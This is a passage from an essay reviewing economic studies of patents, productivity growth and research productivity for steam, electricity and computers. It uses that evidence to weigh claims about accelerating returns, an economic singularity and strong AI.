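A count of patents includes a great many trivial ones. Bryan Kelly and his co-authors tried to pick out the important ones by comparing the words of about nine million American patents from 1840 to 2010. In their method, two patents are similar if they share words that few earlier patents had used. "Alternating current" was a rare phrase when Nikola Tesla patented his motor in 1888, so a later patent that uses it counts as much closer to Tesla's than one that shares only the word "process". They then scored each patent:

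importance = similarity to patents of the next ten years / similarity to patents of the previous five years

If a patent's similarities to later patents add up to 300 and its similarities to earlier ones add up to 100, it scores 3. A routine improvement to a common machine scores lower because it also resembles earlier patents. They subtracted each year's average score, since the language of patents changes over time, and classed the top 10 percent of all patents as breakthroughs.

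The method works moderately well on inventions that people already consider historic. It ranked about 250 of them at the 74th percentile on average, compared with the 54th when Kelly and colleagues ranked them by citations. But it ranked pasteurisation and Morse code in the bottom fifth.

Breakthroughs per head came in three waves, from 1870 to 1880, from 1920 to 1935 and from 1985 onwards. The first wave, which included the telephone and the electric lamp, ended before Edison opened his Pearl Street station, so the spread of electric power cannot have caused it, although the telegraph had already spread across the country. The second wave fits the analogy better, because it began in the decade when electricity reached most homes. But much of it came from chemistry, including plastics such as PVC and nylon, and it is unclear how much electric motors or the grid contributed to these.

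This measure also shows a quiet period between electricity and computers, which suggests that the dip was not just a shortage of trivial patents. Yet the patents for the nuclear reactor, the contraceptive pill and Robert Noyce's microchip of 1961, all from around the middle of the century, score highly. Inventors were developing the core technology of the computer era during the quiet decades, though patent counts barely reflected it.

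If every patent granted in 1925 had been unusually important, subtracting that year's average would have removed the difference from other years. The index can therefore show when outstanding patents were common, but not whether patents in general had become more valuable.

### Testing electricity by its citations

Moser and Nicholas (2004), in *Was electricity a general purpose technology?*, took patents that publicly traded companies held in the 1920s and examined the later patents that cited them. Economists usually measure how evenly such citations are spread across fields with an index of generality:

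generality = 1 − (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + ...)

One measure of how widely a patent is used across fields is 1 − Σs², where each s is the share of the patent's citations that come from one field. A patent with four citations from a single field scores 0, and one with four from different fields scores 1 − 4 × (1/4)², or 0.75. Electrical patents grew faster than any other category in the 1920s, but Moser and Nicholas used citation measures of this kind and rejected the idea that electricity was a general-purpose technology.

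Kander, Enflo and Schön (2007) replied in *In Defense of Electricity as a General Purpose Technology* that patents are the wrong evidence for effects on productivity. They used cointegration, a method for testing whether two quantities that drift over time keep a stable long-run relationship. They found that electrification clearly raised energy productivity, or output per unit of energy, in the branches of Swedish industry that used electricity for several purposes. This is good evidence that electricity changed how factories worked, but it doesn't show that electricity led to more invention, because a factory can save energy without inventing anything.

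*Unravelling the Trail of a GPT* (Petralia, 2017) gave a more direct answer. It also used patents, but measured what inventors were doing at the time instead of whom later inventors cited. Electrical and electronic inventions made up 1.1 percent of American patents in 1850, 6.5 percent in 1890 and 9.6 percent in 1930, and they grew faster than any other large category.

He then searched the text of all other patents for electrical words. These words appeared in fewer than 5 percent of the non-electrical classes into which the Patent Office sorts inventions in 1850, and in more than 80 percent by the end of the 1930s. He also counted how many outside classes appeared on the same patents as electrical ones. By the early 1920s, electrical technology combined with more outside classes than mechanical or chemical technology did.

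The figures for electrical words exaggerate the change, because a class seems to count if even one of its patents uses such a word. If 1 percent of patents in every class mentioned electricity, a class with 2 patents would have a 2 percent chance of containing at least one such patent, and a class with 100 patents would have a 63 percent chance. The Patent Office granted fewer than 1,000 patents in 1850, or about two for each of the present 400 or so classes, and more than 35,000 in 1910. The share of classes that counted would therefore have risen steeply even if inventors' interest in electricity had not changed, though few people would doubt that it did.

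The two methods disagree partly because of when patents began to list citations. The Patent Office has recorded them consistently only since 1947, so most recorded citations to a 1920s patent date from decades later. Alexander Graham Bell's 1876 telephone patent received its first recorded citation in 1956 and had ten by 2018. Kelly and colleagues point out that a five-year-old's 2002 patent for a method of swinging on a swing had eleven, some of them from patents on proteins that bind to DNA. Patent examiners had added many of these citations.

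Citations also miss inventors who use a technology without adding to it. Someone who designs an electric washing machine may buy a motor from a catalogue and never read its patent. Petralia gives the example of a tape recorder that Ampex patented in 1960. The patent cites only mechanical, computing and communications inventions, yet its text is full of electrical terms. Unlike a method based on citations, his would count the tape recorder as a user of electricity.

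Citation tests have had similar trouble with computers. Hall and Trajtenberg (2004), in *Uncovering GPTS with Patent Data*, applied several measures, including generality, the number of citations and the growth of each patent class, to three million American patents from 1967 to 1999. Petralia thinks these measures do not fully capture information technology as a general-purpose technology either. If a test does not clearly identify electricity or computers as general-purpose technologies, the test may well be flawed.

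Petralia's question is more relevant to the claim that inventions multiply, because it matters little whether the inventor of an electric pump cites anybody. But his measures show only that inventors in other fields took up electricity. An engineer who designed an electric pump might otherwise have designed a better steam pump, in which case the number of pumps invented would have stayed the same.

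### Electrical inventions in other industries

Lo and Sutthiphisal (2010) studied downstream invention directly in *Crossover Inventions and Knowledge Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*. In a working version of the study, they searched the American patents of 1890 and 1910 for the word "electric" and read all 3,375 matches. They set aside improvements to electrical technology itself, such as dynamos, lamps and electric railways. That left 374 inventions in 1890 and 800 in 1910 that used electricity in other fields, including an electric razor and a device that stopped a textile machine.

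Most downstream inventions came from outside the centres of the electrical industry. Massachusetts produced more than 20 percent of the basic electrical inventions in 1890 but only about 7 percent of the downstream ones. Schenectady and Pittsburgh, the homes of General Electric and Westinghouse, also had unusually small shares of downstream inventions in 1910. Electrical inventors seldom carried their knowledge into other industries. People whose first patent was for basic electrical technology made only 13 percent of the downstream inventions in 1890 and 12 percent in 1910.

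Downstream inventors mostly worked in places that were inventive in general. With population and density held constant, a state with one percentage point more of the country's patents had about 1.08 points more of the country's downstream electrical inventions. A state with one point more of the country's basic electrical patents had only 0.18 points more.

Many of these inventors had also been to college, 29 percent in 1890 and 45 percent in 1910, compared with fewer than 10 percent of inventors in shoes and textiles. One was Byron Brooks, a former professor of mathematics who improved typewriters and later electrified them. The true gap is probably somewhat smaller. Lo and Sutthiphisal could not find the education of about 60 percent of the downstream inventors, and they searched family and local histories more thoroughly for this group than for the others.

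Lo and Sutthiphisal also tested whether people invented more where factories used more electricity. This is close to testing whether diffusion causes downstream invention. Factory use seemed to help little or even hurt in 1890, but by 1910 it had a clearly positive effect. Even so, the abstract of a 2008 version of the paper lists learning by using among the influences that mattered little.

However, a comparison between states can miss the incentive that a national market gives inventors. An inventor in rural Vermont could sell an electric razor in Chicago, so her reason to invent it depended on how many homes had electricity nationwide. If electrification encouraged inventors in every state equally by creating this market, Lo and Sutthiphisal would have found no difference between states and underestimated its effect.

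### Instruments, computers and a century of world patents

Computers may have affected invention differently from electricity because people also use them to invent. Jovanovic and Rousseau mention simulation and the search for new drugs, and they think that information technology favours the creation of new products more than electricity did. This could explain why the later surge in patents was stronger. But the price of computing relative to other goods also fell by a factor of about 10,000 in four decades, while the price of electricity fell by a factor of 10 over most of a century. Electricity might also have set off a larger surge if its price had fallen as quickly.

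Koutroumpis and colleagues looked for such methods of invention in patents from about 160 patent offices. They based their conclusions on roughly 54 million patents granted from 1920 to 2000, because newer ones had had little time to be cited. They compared how often inventors cited patents in each field, after adjusting for the year, the patent office, the number of patents in the field and several other differences.

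Control instruments, which regulate machinery, received more citations than average throughout the period. Citations to digital communications rose steeply after 1970. Computer technology was also cited more than average after 1970, especially in the 1990s, but its lead was smaller and less persistent, which surprised the researchers.

Before 1970, electrical instrument patents received about 1.32 more citations from other sectors than comparable patents did, and mechanical instrument patents received 1.39 more. After 1970, the advantage rose to 1.71 for electrical instruments and fell to 1.08 for mechanical ones. Inventors in other sectors seem to have moved from mechanical to electronic tools at about the time the microprocessor appeared.

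These results concern the relative influence of different fields. Koutroumpis and colleagues adjusted for growth in the number of patents, so they could not have found that electronics raised the total number. Citations also don't distinguish between using an instrument in the laboratory and borrowing an idea from its design. Patents for analysing biological materials, for example, drew more citations from the 1980s and at first looked like a new method of invention, but the highly cited ones tended to be classed under data processing and digital communications as well.

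### Core, downstream and total invention

Lo and Sutthiphisal's counts let readers compare the core technology, its downstream uses and invention as a whole over two decades when electric motors were spreading through factories.

| American patents | 1890 | 1910 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic electrical technology | 639 | 598 | −6% |
| Electric lighting, transport and welding | 503 | 461 | −8% |
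| Electrical inventions in other industries | 374 | 800 | +114% |
| All patents | 25,322 | 35,168 | +39% |

Downstream invention more than doubled, as the analogy predicts, but the 426 additional inventions were only about 4 percent of the increase in all patents. Even if diffusion caused all of them, something else must account for the other 96 percent or so, unless electricity also contributed to inventions whose patents don't mention it. It may have, for instance by giving toolmakers steadier power. The effect could also have been larger in the 1920s, when electricity was spreading quickly to homes and many more people could buy appliances.

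The spread of electricity must have contributed something to the increase in downstream inventions, since an electric razor is worth little to people without electricity. It is less clear whether it made people invent more overall. Without it, some inventors would have worked on other razors instead, and none of these studies measures how many other inventions the electrical ones replaced.

Much of the growth in electrical patenting came too early for electric power to have caused it. The electrical share of patents rose from 1.6 percent in 1870 to 6.5 percent in 1890, when hardly any factories had electric motors, and then more slowly to 9.6 percent in 1930. Customers may well have paid for later improvements, as the theory of general-purpose technologies predicts, but better motors and generators also persuaded more customers to buy. The patent shares alone are not enough to separate these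 effects.

Nobody has shown that the spread of electricity or computers raised the total amount of invention. The evidence is better for computers, because patents per head clearly rose after about 1980, but the main reason to connect that rise to computers is still its timing. Jovanovic and Rousseau compared 15 manufacturing industries to see whether those that used more electricity in 1929 had more new firms join the stock market since 1890. The relationship was positive but weak, explaining 3 percent of the variation, and their comparison for computers was also inconclusive. New firms are also only a rough measure of invention. A better test would compare the patents of similar towns that got electricity at different times for reasons unrelated to their inventors, such as their distance from a waterfall.

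## Whether productivity growth rose as well

A technology can raise productivity even if it prompts no extra inventions, because people may put existing ones to wider use. Economists look for such effects with growth accounting. They multiply the growth of each input by its share of national income, so a workforce that grows 1 percent a year and earns 60 percent of all income contributes 0.6 percentage points of growth. They attribute the rest of output growth to total factor productivity.

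### Steam

In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, Crafts (2004) used this method to estimate how much steam added to the growth of British output per worker. He counted both the growth in steam power per worker and the fall in its cost. Between 1870 and 1910, for example, the horsepower of stationary engines per worker grew 3.9 percent a year. The owners of these engines received about 2.2 percent of national income, so the added horsepower contributed 0.09 percentage points of growth a year. The annual cost of one horsepower also fell from £7.90 to about £4 in constant prices. On the 9.7 million horsepower in use in 1910, that saved about £38 million, or 1.84 percent of national output. Spread over forty years, the saving adds another 0.05 points a year.

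The table gives his estimates in percentage points of growth a year.

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Steamships | All steam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | | | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | | | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

Thirty years of growth at 0.02 percent a year make workers only 0.6 percent more productive, so hardly anyone could have noticed steam's effect before 1830. The effect peaked about a hundred years after Watt's engine, once engineers had learned to use high-pressure steam. Watt's engine burned 12.5 pounds of coal to supply one horsepower for an hour, while mid-nineteenth-century engines burned 5. At the peak, most of the gain came from railways, and engines in mines and factories never added more than 0.14 percentage points a year.

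Crafts's figures for the whole economy imply that output per worker grew about 1.15 percent a year between 1831 and 1873, and steam accounts for roughly a quarter of that. The economic historian Robert Fogel argued that one should count only the cost savings from a new technology, because without it investors would have earned a normal return on something else. Counting only those savings lowers steam's contribution in 1850–1870 from 0.41 percentage points a year to 0.21.

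None of these estimates includes the inventions that steam prompted in other industries, which matter most to the accelerating-returns argument. Growth accounting records them as total factor productivity in the industries that made them. Steam could have contributed little this way at first, because total factor productivity in the whole British economy grew only 0.3 percent a year between 1780 and 1831. It could have contributed more later, when total factor productivity grew 0.75 percent a year. Crafts thinks the Corliss engine, which supplied smoother power and reached Britain in 1861, may have helped manufacturers build larger factories. Steamships may also have helped countries specialise by making trade cheaper.

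Productivity growth rose as Britain industrialised, from about zero in 1760–1780 to 0.3 percent and then 0.75 percent a year, where it stayed until the end of the nineteenth century. This was a lasting increase in the pace of progress, but accelerating returns would require the pace to keep rising.

### Electricity and computers

Computers contributed more to productivity growth than steam ever did, and sooner after their introduction. Crafts compared his results with estimates by the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, who found that information technology added 0.68 points a year to American labour productivity growth in 1974–1990 and 1.79 points in 1996–2001. Part of the difference comes from how statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, but Crafts thinks this adds less than 0.2 points. He suggests the real puzzle may be why people expected so much of computers so soon.

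Computers can contribute a lot to productivity growth without growth speeding up. American labour productivity grew only 1.36 percent a year in 1974–1990, and computers supplied half of that. If computers add 0.7 points and the contribution from everything else falls by 1 point, growth falls even though the new technology is working well.

The evidence on electricity is mixed. Jovanovic and Rousseau found slower productivity growth early in both the electrical and the computer era, as one would expect if complements were missing. But the later boost was far from universal. Ristuccia and Solomou compared five industrial countries in *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?* and found that the gains varied so much between countries and industries that they doubt the theory can predict growth for countries or industries.

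Petralia found a clearer effect by comparing American counties between 1860 and 1930. He counted a county as an adopter of electrical technology if its inventors had received an electrical patent in the five years before a census. With other characteristics held constant, manufacturing output per head grew about 12 percent more between censuses in these counties than in others. Wages were also higher there. The effect was statistically significant only after the 1910s, which fits David's account of a long delay.

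Prosperous counties may have attracted electrical inventors, so Petralia also used patents from before 1876 to predict which counties would have such inventors between 1900 and 1930. This made the estimated effect on growth more than seven times as large, implying that adoption more than doubled a county's manufacturing output per head relative to other counties, which is hard to believe. Counties with electrical inventors in the 1860s probably had other lasting advantages, such as good workshops, though Petralia reports similar results after controlling for the counties' earlier characteristics.

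His results and the comparison of five countries can also both be right. If a manufacturer moves to a county with many electrical engineers, that county grows and the one she left shrinks, with no gain to the country as a whole. Patents also show where people invented electrical devices, and a county could buy motors without inventing any.

In the United States as a whole, patenting and productivity growth did not consistently rise together. In the figures compiled by Nordhaus (2017) in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, growth in total factor productivity rose from the late nineteenth century, peaked in the 1950s and slowed sharply after 1970. That peak came during the quiet period for patents, and productivity was growing slowly when patenting surged after 1980. Inventions may take decades to affect productivity, or patent counts may be a poor measure of the inventions that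 raise it. In either case, a rise in patenting or in productivity growth is weak evidence that the other rose at the same time.

### The productivity J-curve

Official figures may also miss some of the early gains. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) argues that firms adopting a general-purpose technology spend heavily on redesigning procedures, training staff and developing new products. National accounts often do not treat this spending as investment, so the firms appear to use more labour to produce less. Later the new procedures help them produce more, and statisticians attribute too much of the increase to productivity because they never recorded the asset behind it. Plotted over time, the error in measured productivity dips and then rises, forming a J.

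Suppose a firm has 100 workers who make 100 units of goods a year. For five years, 10 of them redesign how the firm works, and the other 90 make 90 units a year. Measured productivity falls by 10 percent. But the 10 also create new procedures worth 10 units each year, so the firm's true output is still 100.

All 100 workers then return to making goods and, with the new procedures, produce 112 units a year. Measured productivity has risen 24 percent from its low point. But the procedures cost 50 units to create. If a machine of that value would normally have to earn 5 units a year, 5 of the 12 extra units are the return on an investment, and the true productivity gain is 7 percent. If the firm keeps spending the same amount on new procedures each year, the error in its measured growth eventually disappears, because the uncounted spending and the uncounted benefits grow at the same rate.

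Unlike in Helpman and Trajtenberg's model, the slump here is partly an illusion. Optimists could therefore explain away any bad figures as hidden investment, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues look for the hidden assets in share prices. If a firm buys $1 million of computers and investors value the firm at $3 million more, the researchers take the extra $2 million as an estimate of the value of the training and procedures that go with the computers. This check is independent but imperfect, because investors are sometimes too optimistic and also pay more for firms that face little competition.

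Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that American total factor productivity, counting hidden assets related to computers and software, was 11.3 percent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above it at the end of 2017. The adjusted level rose about 4 percent relative to the official one over those thirteen years, so the official figures understated growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year. They found the effect of AI was still small but growing.

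These corrections do not explain why productivity growth slowed after 2004, as it did in 27 of 32 OECD countries according to Syverson (2022) in *The Productivity J-Curve*, a talk based on the same research. The gap of 11.3 percent had built up before the slowdown, so the official figures also understated growth in the faster years. If the gap took thirty years to build up, they missed about 0.36 percentage points of growth a year. Correcting both periods would then make the slowdown slightly larger.

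### Hanson's two jumps

In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, the economist Robin Hanson writes that world output doubled about every 900 years for most of the past 7,000 years. Growth sped up in the last few centuries until output was doubling about every 15 years, or 60 times as fast. He finds an earlier jump at the start of farming, when the human population began doubling about 250 times as fast. Hunter-gatherer populations had doubled about every quarter of a million years.

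If a third jump followed the same pattern, growth would speed up by a factor of between 60 and 250. Dividing fifteen years by those factors gives a doubling time of between three weeks and three months. (Hanson himself writes "from a week to a month", which is shorter than his own figures imply.)

Hanson's theory, like Kurzweil's, predicts a singularity, but it holds that growth is steady for long periods and changes pace only at rare jumps. Hanson points out that world output grew fairly steadily between 1950 and 2003, with no visible effect from any single technology and little sign of recent acceleration. Computers were one of many innovations that left the growth rate roughly unchanged. If he is right, the Industrial Revolution as a whole is a precedent for a great acceleration, but the spread of computers is not.

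Two jumps are a very small sample for predicting a third. If we treat the factors of 60 and 250 as random draws from a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the standard 90 percent range for a third draw runs from about 0.05 to 300,000. A change at the low end would slow growth to a twentieth of its current rate, while one at the high end would make the economy double every half hour. The two jumps also cannot show that a third change will happen at all.

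Hanson tries to judge when the next jump in growth will come by counting how many times the economy doubled in each era. It doubled nine times in the hunting era and seven times in the farming era, and it had already doubled ten times in the industrial era when he wrote. He takes this to mean that a jump may be overdue, though it could equally mean that the number of doublings has no bearing on when an era ends. Hanson admits that it would be foolish to confidently expect every pattern to continue, but he thinks it would also be foolish to ignore the patterns people can see.

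He has a better argument for why machine intelligence could cause such a jump. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so a machine that could replace human labour would affect nearly everything. A technology that made factories almost free would matter far less, because the cost of capital for manufacturing is under 10 percent of American output. He expects the machines to be computer copies of human brains, which owners could produce much faster than parents can raise and educate children. But in his account, as in Good's and Vinge's, the machines come before the jump, so the jump cannot make strong AI arrive sooner.

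### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus asked whether the economy already shows signs of approaching a singularity, which he defined as growth of more than 20 percent a year. Faster computers alone cannot cause one, because people also need food, energy and other things that computers cannot supply. Whether one occurs depends on how easily firms can substitute computing for labour and other inputs.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how readily firms replace labor with computing as computing gets cheaper. Suppose the price of computing halves relative to wages. With an elasticity of 1.25, firms use about 2.4 times as much computing per worker, and their spending on it rises 19 percent relative to their spending on wages. With an elasticity of 0.8, they use only 1.7 times as much, and their relative spending falls 13 percent. In the first case, computing takes up a growing share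 of the economy, and overall growth rises towards the very fast growth of computing. In the second, computing's share shrinks until further improvements hardly affect overall growth.

Nordhaus simulated an economy with an elasticity of 1.25, a constant workforce and information capital that improves 10 percent a year. Growth rose slowly for decades and became explosive after about 70 years. Workers received a shrinking share of income, but their wages rose faster and faster because total income grew so quickly.

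He then ran six tests on American data.

| What an approaching singularity should look like | Result | What he found |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Ambiguous | Close to 1 |
| Accelerating productivity growth | Failed | Slower growth since 1970 |
| Rising share of income going to capital | Passed | About 0.5 points a year since 2000 |
| Capital growing ever faster than output | Failed | Ratio of capital to output slowly falling |
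| Information capital becoming a larger share of all capital | Passed | Rising, but still far from dominant |
| Hidden productivity gains outside information technology | Failed | No broad acceleration |

Even the tests that passed implied that the singularity was about a century away. In his simulation, growth reached 20 percent a year when capital received about 80 percent of income. The actual share was around 40 percent, and if it kept rising by 0.47 percentage points a year, it would reach 80 percent in about 2100. He concluded that the singularity was not near. He also found that consumers were shifting their spending slightly away from the goods whose prices were falling fastest.

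The failed tests are good evidence that computers had not set off runaway growth by the mid-2010s, but they are much weaker evidence about the future. The elasticity test is the most important, because elasticities slightly above and slightly below 1 eventually lead to opposite results, and its outcome was ambiguous. Projecting capital's share in a straight line also leaves out the acceleration that the theory predicts. In Nordhaus's simulation, little out of the ordinary happens in the first few decades. A commenter in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an online discussion of the paper, also objected that the tests use rather little data from a short period.

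The 2017 version uses data that end in 2015 or earlier. The journal version, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2021), also appeared before chatbots came into wide use. Past data may also be a poor guide to strong AI, because earlier machines mostly helped people do their jobs. In Nordhaus's example, going from two pilots to one on an aeroplane doubles output per pilot, but going from one to none removes the need for pilots.

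A later review, Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?*, judged growth of 30 percent a year by 2100 "plausible but far from certain". One obstacle it considers is that a few tasks might be hard to automate and hold back everything else. Suppose machines take over 90 percent of the work in every industry and do it instantly, but the other 10 percent takes people as long as before. Once everyone has moved to the remaining tasks, output is ten times as high and cannot rise further until those tasks speed up too. If the change took twenty years, growth would average about 12 percent a year, far faster than in any rich country today but well below Nordhaus's threshold.

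## Whether new ideas are getting harder to find

The main objection to accelerating returns is that new ideas may get harder to find as people use up the easy ones. Even an economy run by machines needs new ideas to keep improving. Each advance gives inventors better tools, but it may also leave them with harder problems and more to learn before they can contribute. The economist Benjamin Jones found in 2009 that inventors were receiving their first patents at older ages and that research teams were growing.

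Economists test the objection by measuring research productivity, the proportional improvement people get per unit of research effort. If 100 engineers make chips 40 percent better each year, each engineer contributes 0.4 percentage points. By definition,

growth rate = research productivity × research effort

Suppose a company has 100 engineers, and each adds 0.4 percentage points to the yearly improvement in its chips, for a total of 40 percent. If the work becomes twice as hard, so that each engineer adds only 0.2 points, the company needs 200 engineers to keep improving its chips by 40 percent a year. Progress on a logarithmic graph would still be a straight line, so you couldn't tell from the line that the work had become harder. If the difficulty doubles every ten years, the company will need 3,200 engineers after fifty years to match the growth that 100 achieved at the start.

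### Chips, crops and medicine

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), Bloom, Jones and colleagues looked for this pattern in several industries and in the American economy as a whole. They measured effort by dividing research spending by the average income of college-educated men, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. A laboratory that spends $10 million when average income is $50,000 counts as 200 researchers, even if half the money is spent on equipment.

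| Case | Period | Research effort multiplied by | Research productivity divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18 | 18 |
| Corn seed | 1969–2009 | 23 | 52 |
| Wheat seed | 1969–2009 | 6 | 12 |
| New drugs | 1970–2014 | 9 | 5 |
| Heart disease (clinical trials) | 1968–2011 | 24 | 25 |
| Whole US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23 | 41 |

The chip figures concern Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Bloom and colleagues treated this pace as constant and added up the research spending of about 40 chip makers and equipment suppliers. Research productivity fell eightfold by their narrowest measure for the whole industry, but about 350-fold when they counted only Intel and AMD, mostly because those two firms were so small in 1971. In the version published in 2020, they still estimated that the number of researchers had increased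 more than 18-fold.

Corn had the steepest fall in research productivity in the table, even though its breeders had the hybrid method that Griliches called the invention of a method of inventing. A method of inventing can evidently run into diminishing returns. The crop figures are less certain than those for chips, because yields also depend on the weather and on what farmers choose to plant. They also depend on what counts as research. When Bloom and colleagues included work on pesticides and herbicides, the fall for corn shrank to 12-fold, and research productivity for cotton rose slightly.

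In medicine, Bloom and colleagues compared years of life saved with the number of research publications. Each published clinical trial on cancer was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 Americans in 1985, but just over one year in 2006. However, the figure had risen in the decade before 1985, so ideas can get easier to find for a while before they get harder. Counting trials also gives a study of 50 patients the same weight as one of 10,000. When Bloom and colleagues counted all cancer publications instead of only trials, research productivity fell by a factor of just 1.2 between 1975 and 2006.

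Kurzweil claims that a new technology takes over whenever an old one levels off. If he is right, research productivity could fall within every technology and still hold up overall, because people would keep moving to new fields. Bloom and colleagues considered this possibility and found that research productivity for the whole economy had halved about every 13 years. Their measure of research effort is rough, since it includes spending on software, books and films, but only a very large error could explain all of the 41-fold fall they found.

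### What this does to Kurzweil's use of Moore's law

In Kurzweil's formulas for computing, the growth rate is proportional to a term for resources. If the resources that go into chip design rise 18-fold, chips should improve 18 times as fast. At that rate, transistor counts would have been doubling about every six weeks by 2014, but they were still doubling about every two years. The extra resources for chip design were supposed to make the growth rate itself grow exponentially, but they only kept it steady.

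Kurzweil could reply that better tools did make engineers more productive. Over those 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip rose about three-million-fold with 18 times the research effort, so the industry was adding about 165,000 times as many transistors per researcher each year. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* raises a similar objection to using constant percentage growth as the benchmark. A claim about how much each engineer accomplishes doesn't need that benchmark. But Kurzweil's law is about percentage growth, and by that measure each engineer accomplished far less.

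Chips are nevertheless one of the better cases for accelerating returns. Bloom and colleagues measure diminishing returns by β, the percentage by which research productivity falls for each 1 percent improvement in the technology. They estimate β at 0.2 for chips and 3.4 for the whole economy. At 0.2, each doubling of chip density made the next one only about 15 percent harder. Research productivity in chips fell as far as it did because engineers achieved more than twenty doublings.

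With β one can also work out what happens if research effort stops growing. If technology initially grows at a rate g, its growth rate after t years will be

g/(1 + βgt)

If the number of chip engineers stayed constant, the rate at which chips improve would fall from 35 percent a year (a doubling every two years, compounded continuously) to about 21 percent after ten years and 15 percent after twenty. Productivity growth in the whole economy would fall from 1.5 percent a year to about 0.7 percent after twenty years. The feedback exponent for chips with a constant number of engineers is 0.8, and it would have to exceed 1 for a runaway.

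### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, the cofounder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made a similar objection to Kurzweil in 2011. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that strong AI needs software as well as hardware, and that people can get that software only by understanding the brain in detail, copying it, or building something equivalent from scratch. Scientists would have to speed up enormously to understand the brain well enough by 2045, but Allen and Greaves expected a "complexity brake" instead. In a passage that appears in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that the brain's structure is getting harder to understand "as we learn more", because a closer look reveals more variation between neurons.

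In *Kurzweil Responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had cited only his 2001 essay and ignored the arguments in his book. He also thought that Allen had greatly overestimated the brain's complexity. He calculated that the genome, which contains the brain's design, could be compressed to about 50 million bytes, smaller than many computer programs. The brain can have trillions of connections because it repeats the same patterns.

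This is a good argument against the idea that every circuit in the brain has a separate design. It doesn't show that the design is easy to work out, because short instructions can have consequences that take people a long time to understand. The rules of chess, for example, fit on a page, but players have been studying the game for centuries.

The argument about neuroscience has also mattered less than either side expected. AI researchers have made most of their progress since 2012 by training neural networks on large amounts of data, without a detailed understanding of the brain. Allen and Greaves did list building AI from scratch as a possible route, so for their forecast to hold, something must slow that route as well as brain science.

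### Huebner's count of innovations

In 2005 the physicist Jonathan Huebner made the more sweeping claim that innovation per person had peaked in 1873. He took about 7,200 innovations from a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by the world's population. By his own time the rate had fallen to about seven innovations a year per billion people, the same as in 1600, and he expected it to reach the level of the Dark Ages by 2024.

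Kurzweil called the list of innovations arbitrary, and the futurist John Smart argued that much modern innovation happens inside machines, where people hardly notice it. Both criticisms seem fair. Huebner's method has the same weakness as the lists of milestones Kurzweil used to show acceleration, because both depend on what historians think worth including.

Dividing by population also hides how much the total grew. The world had roughly 550 million people in 1600 and 6.5 billion in 2005. Seven innovations per billion people a year would mean about 4 innovations in 1600 and 45 in 2005. The total matters more for forecasting strong AI, because AI researchers can use an invention no matter how many people were alive at the time. Most people born since 1873 never had the chance to become inventors, so a falling rate per person doesn't show that inventors were running out of ideas.

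Huebner also found that American patents per head had peaked around 1915, but the rate has since passed that peak. The Patent Office granted about 430 patents per million Americans in 1915 and about 930 in 2015. Roughly half of the 2015 patents went to foreign inventors, though, so inventors living in the United States had only returned to about their old rate. They did so with far more money and many more trained scientists, which fits Bloom and colleagues' findings better than it fits a new Dark Age.

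### Growth and patents

Bloom and colleagues inferred ideas from growth, so anything else that slowed growth would look like a shortage of ideas. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, counted patents instead. They matched American patents to the records of nearly all private employers from 1977 onwards and found that patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose to about 1.5 times their initial level. The figure fell among publicly traded companies, but those companies hold a shrinking share of patents. Breakthrough patents per dollar surged and then fell back, but still ended above their initial level.

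Extra research spending also seems to yield more patents than it used to. A firm that doubled its research spending could expect about 20 percent more patents in the late 1970s and about 39 percent more by 2012–2016. Returns still diminish within each firm, since doubling spending yields much less than double the patents.

Fort and colleagues then looked at whether patents still lead to growth. Firms whose stock of patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this link was stronger in 2012–2017 than in 1977–1982. The part of growth that a firm's own patents do not explain, however, declined after the early 1990s. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may be benefiting less from one another's ideas, though they did not test this.

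Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* blames markets for slow growth. If breeders develop better corn but farmers don't buy the seed, yields will stagnate even though the research succeeded. The essay cites evidence that less productive American firms have gained market share from more productive ones, which would slow growth no matter how many ideas people had. Fort and colleagues mention another possibility, from 2024 work by Ekerdt and Wu. As more people choose research over other jobs, the mix of researchers changes, which can temporarily lower measured research productivity.

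These explanations may account for part of the economy-wide fall, but they do little to explain the result for chips. That result matters most to the argument about strong AI, because AI runs on chips. Anyone can count the transistors on a new chip, and the count does not depend on how many people buy the chip or which firm has the largest market share.

Whether Fort and Bloom disagree depends on what each patent contributes. Suppose a country has 1,000 patents and adds 50 a year. Later it has 10,000, spends three times as much on research, and adds 225 a year. Patents per dollar have risen by half, but the stock of patents is growing 2.25 percent a year instead of 5 percent. Research productivity as Bloom defines it has fallen by a factor of almost 7 if each patent adds a fixed amount of knowledge, but has risen by half if each patent improves something by the same percentage. Bloom and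 colleagues define an idea in the second way, so the new patent figures would be a serious problem for them if patents were ideas in that sense.

But nobody has shown that the average patent still brings as large a percentage improvement as it did in 1977. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that patents cover only some ideas, and that more patents from extra research do not guarantee faster growth in the stock of ideas. Their findings are a good reason to doubt that inventors have become less productive in general, but not evidence that returns are accelerating, because growth stayed roughly flat while research spending tripled.

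### How far the objection goes

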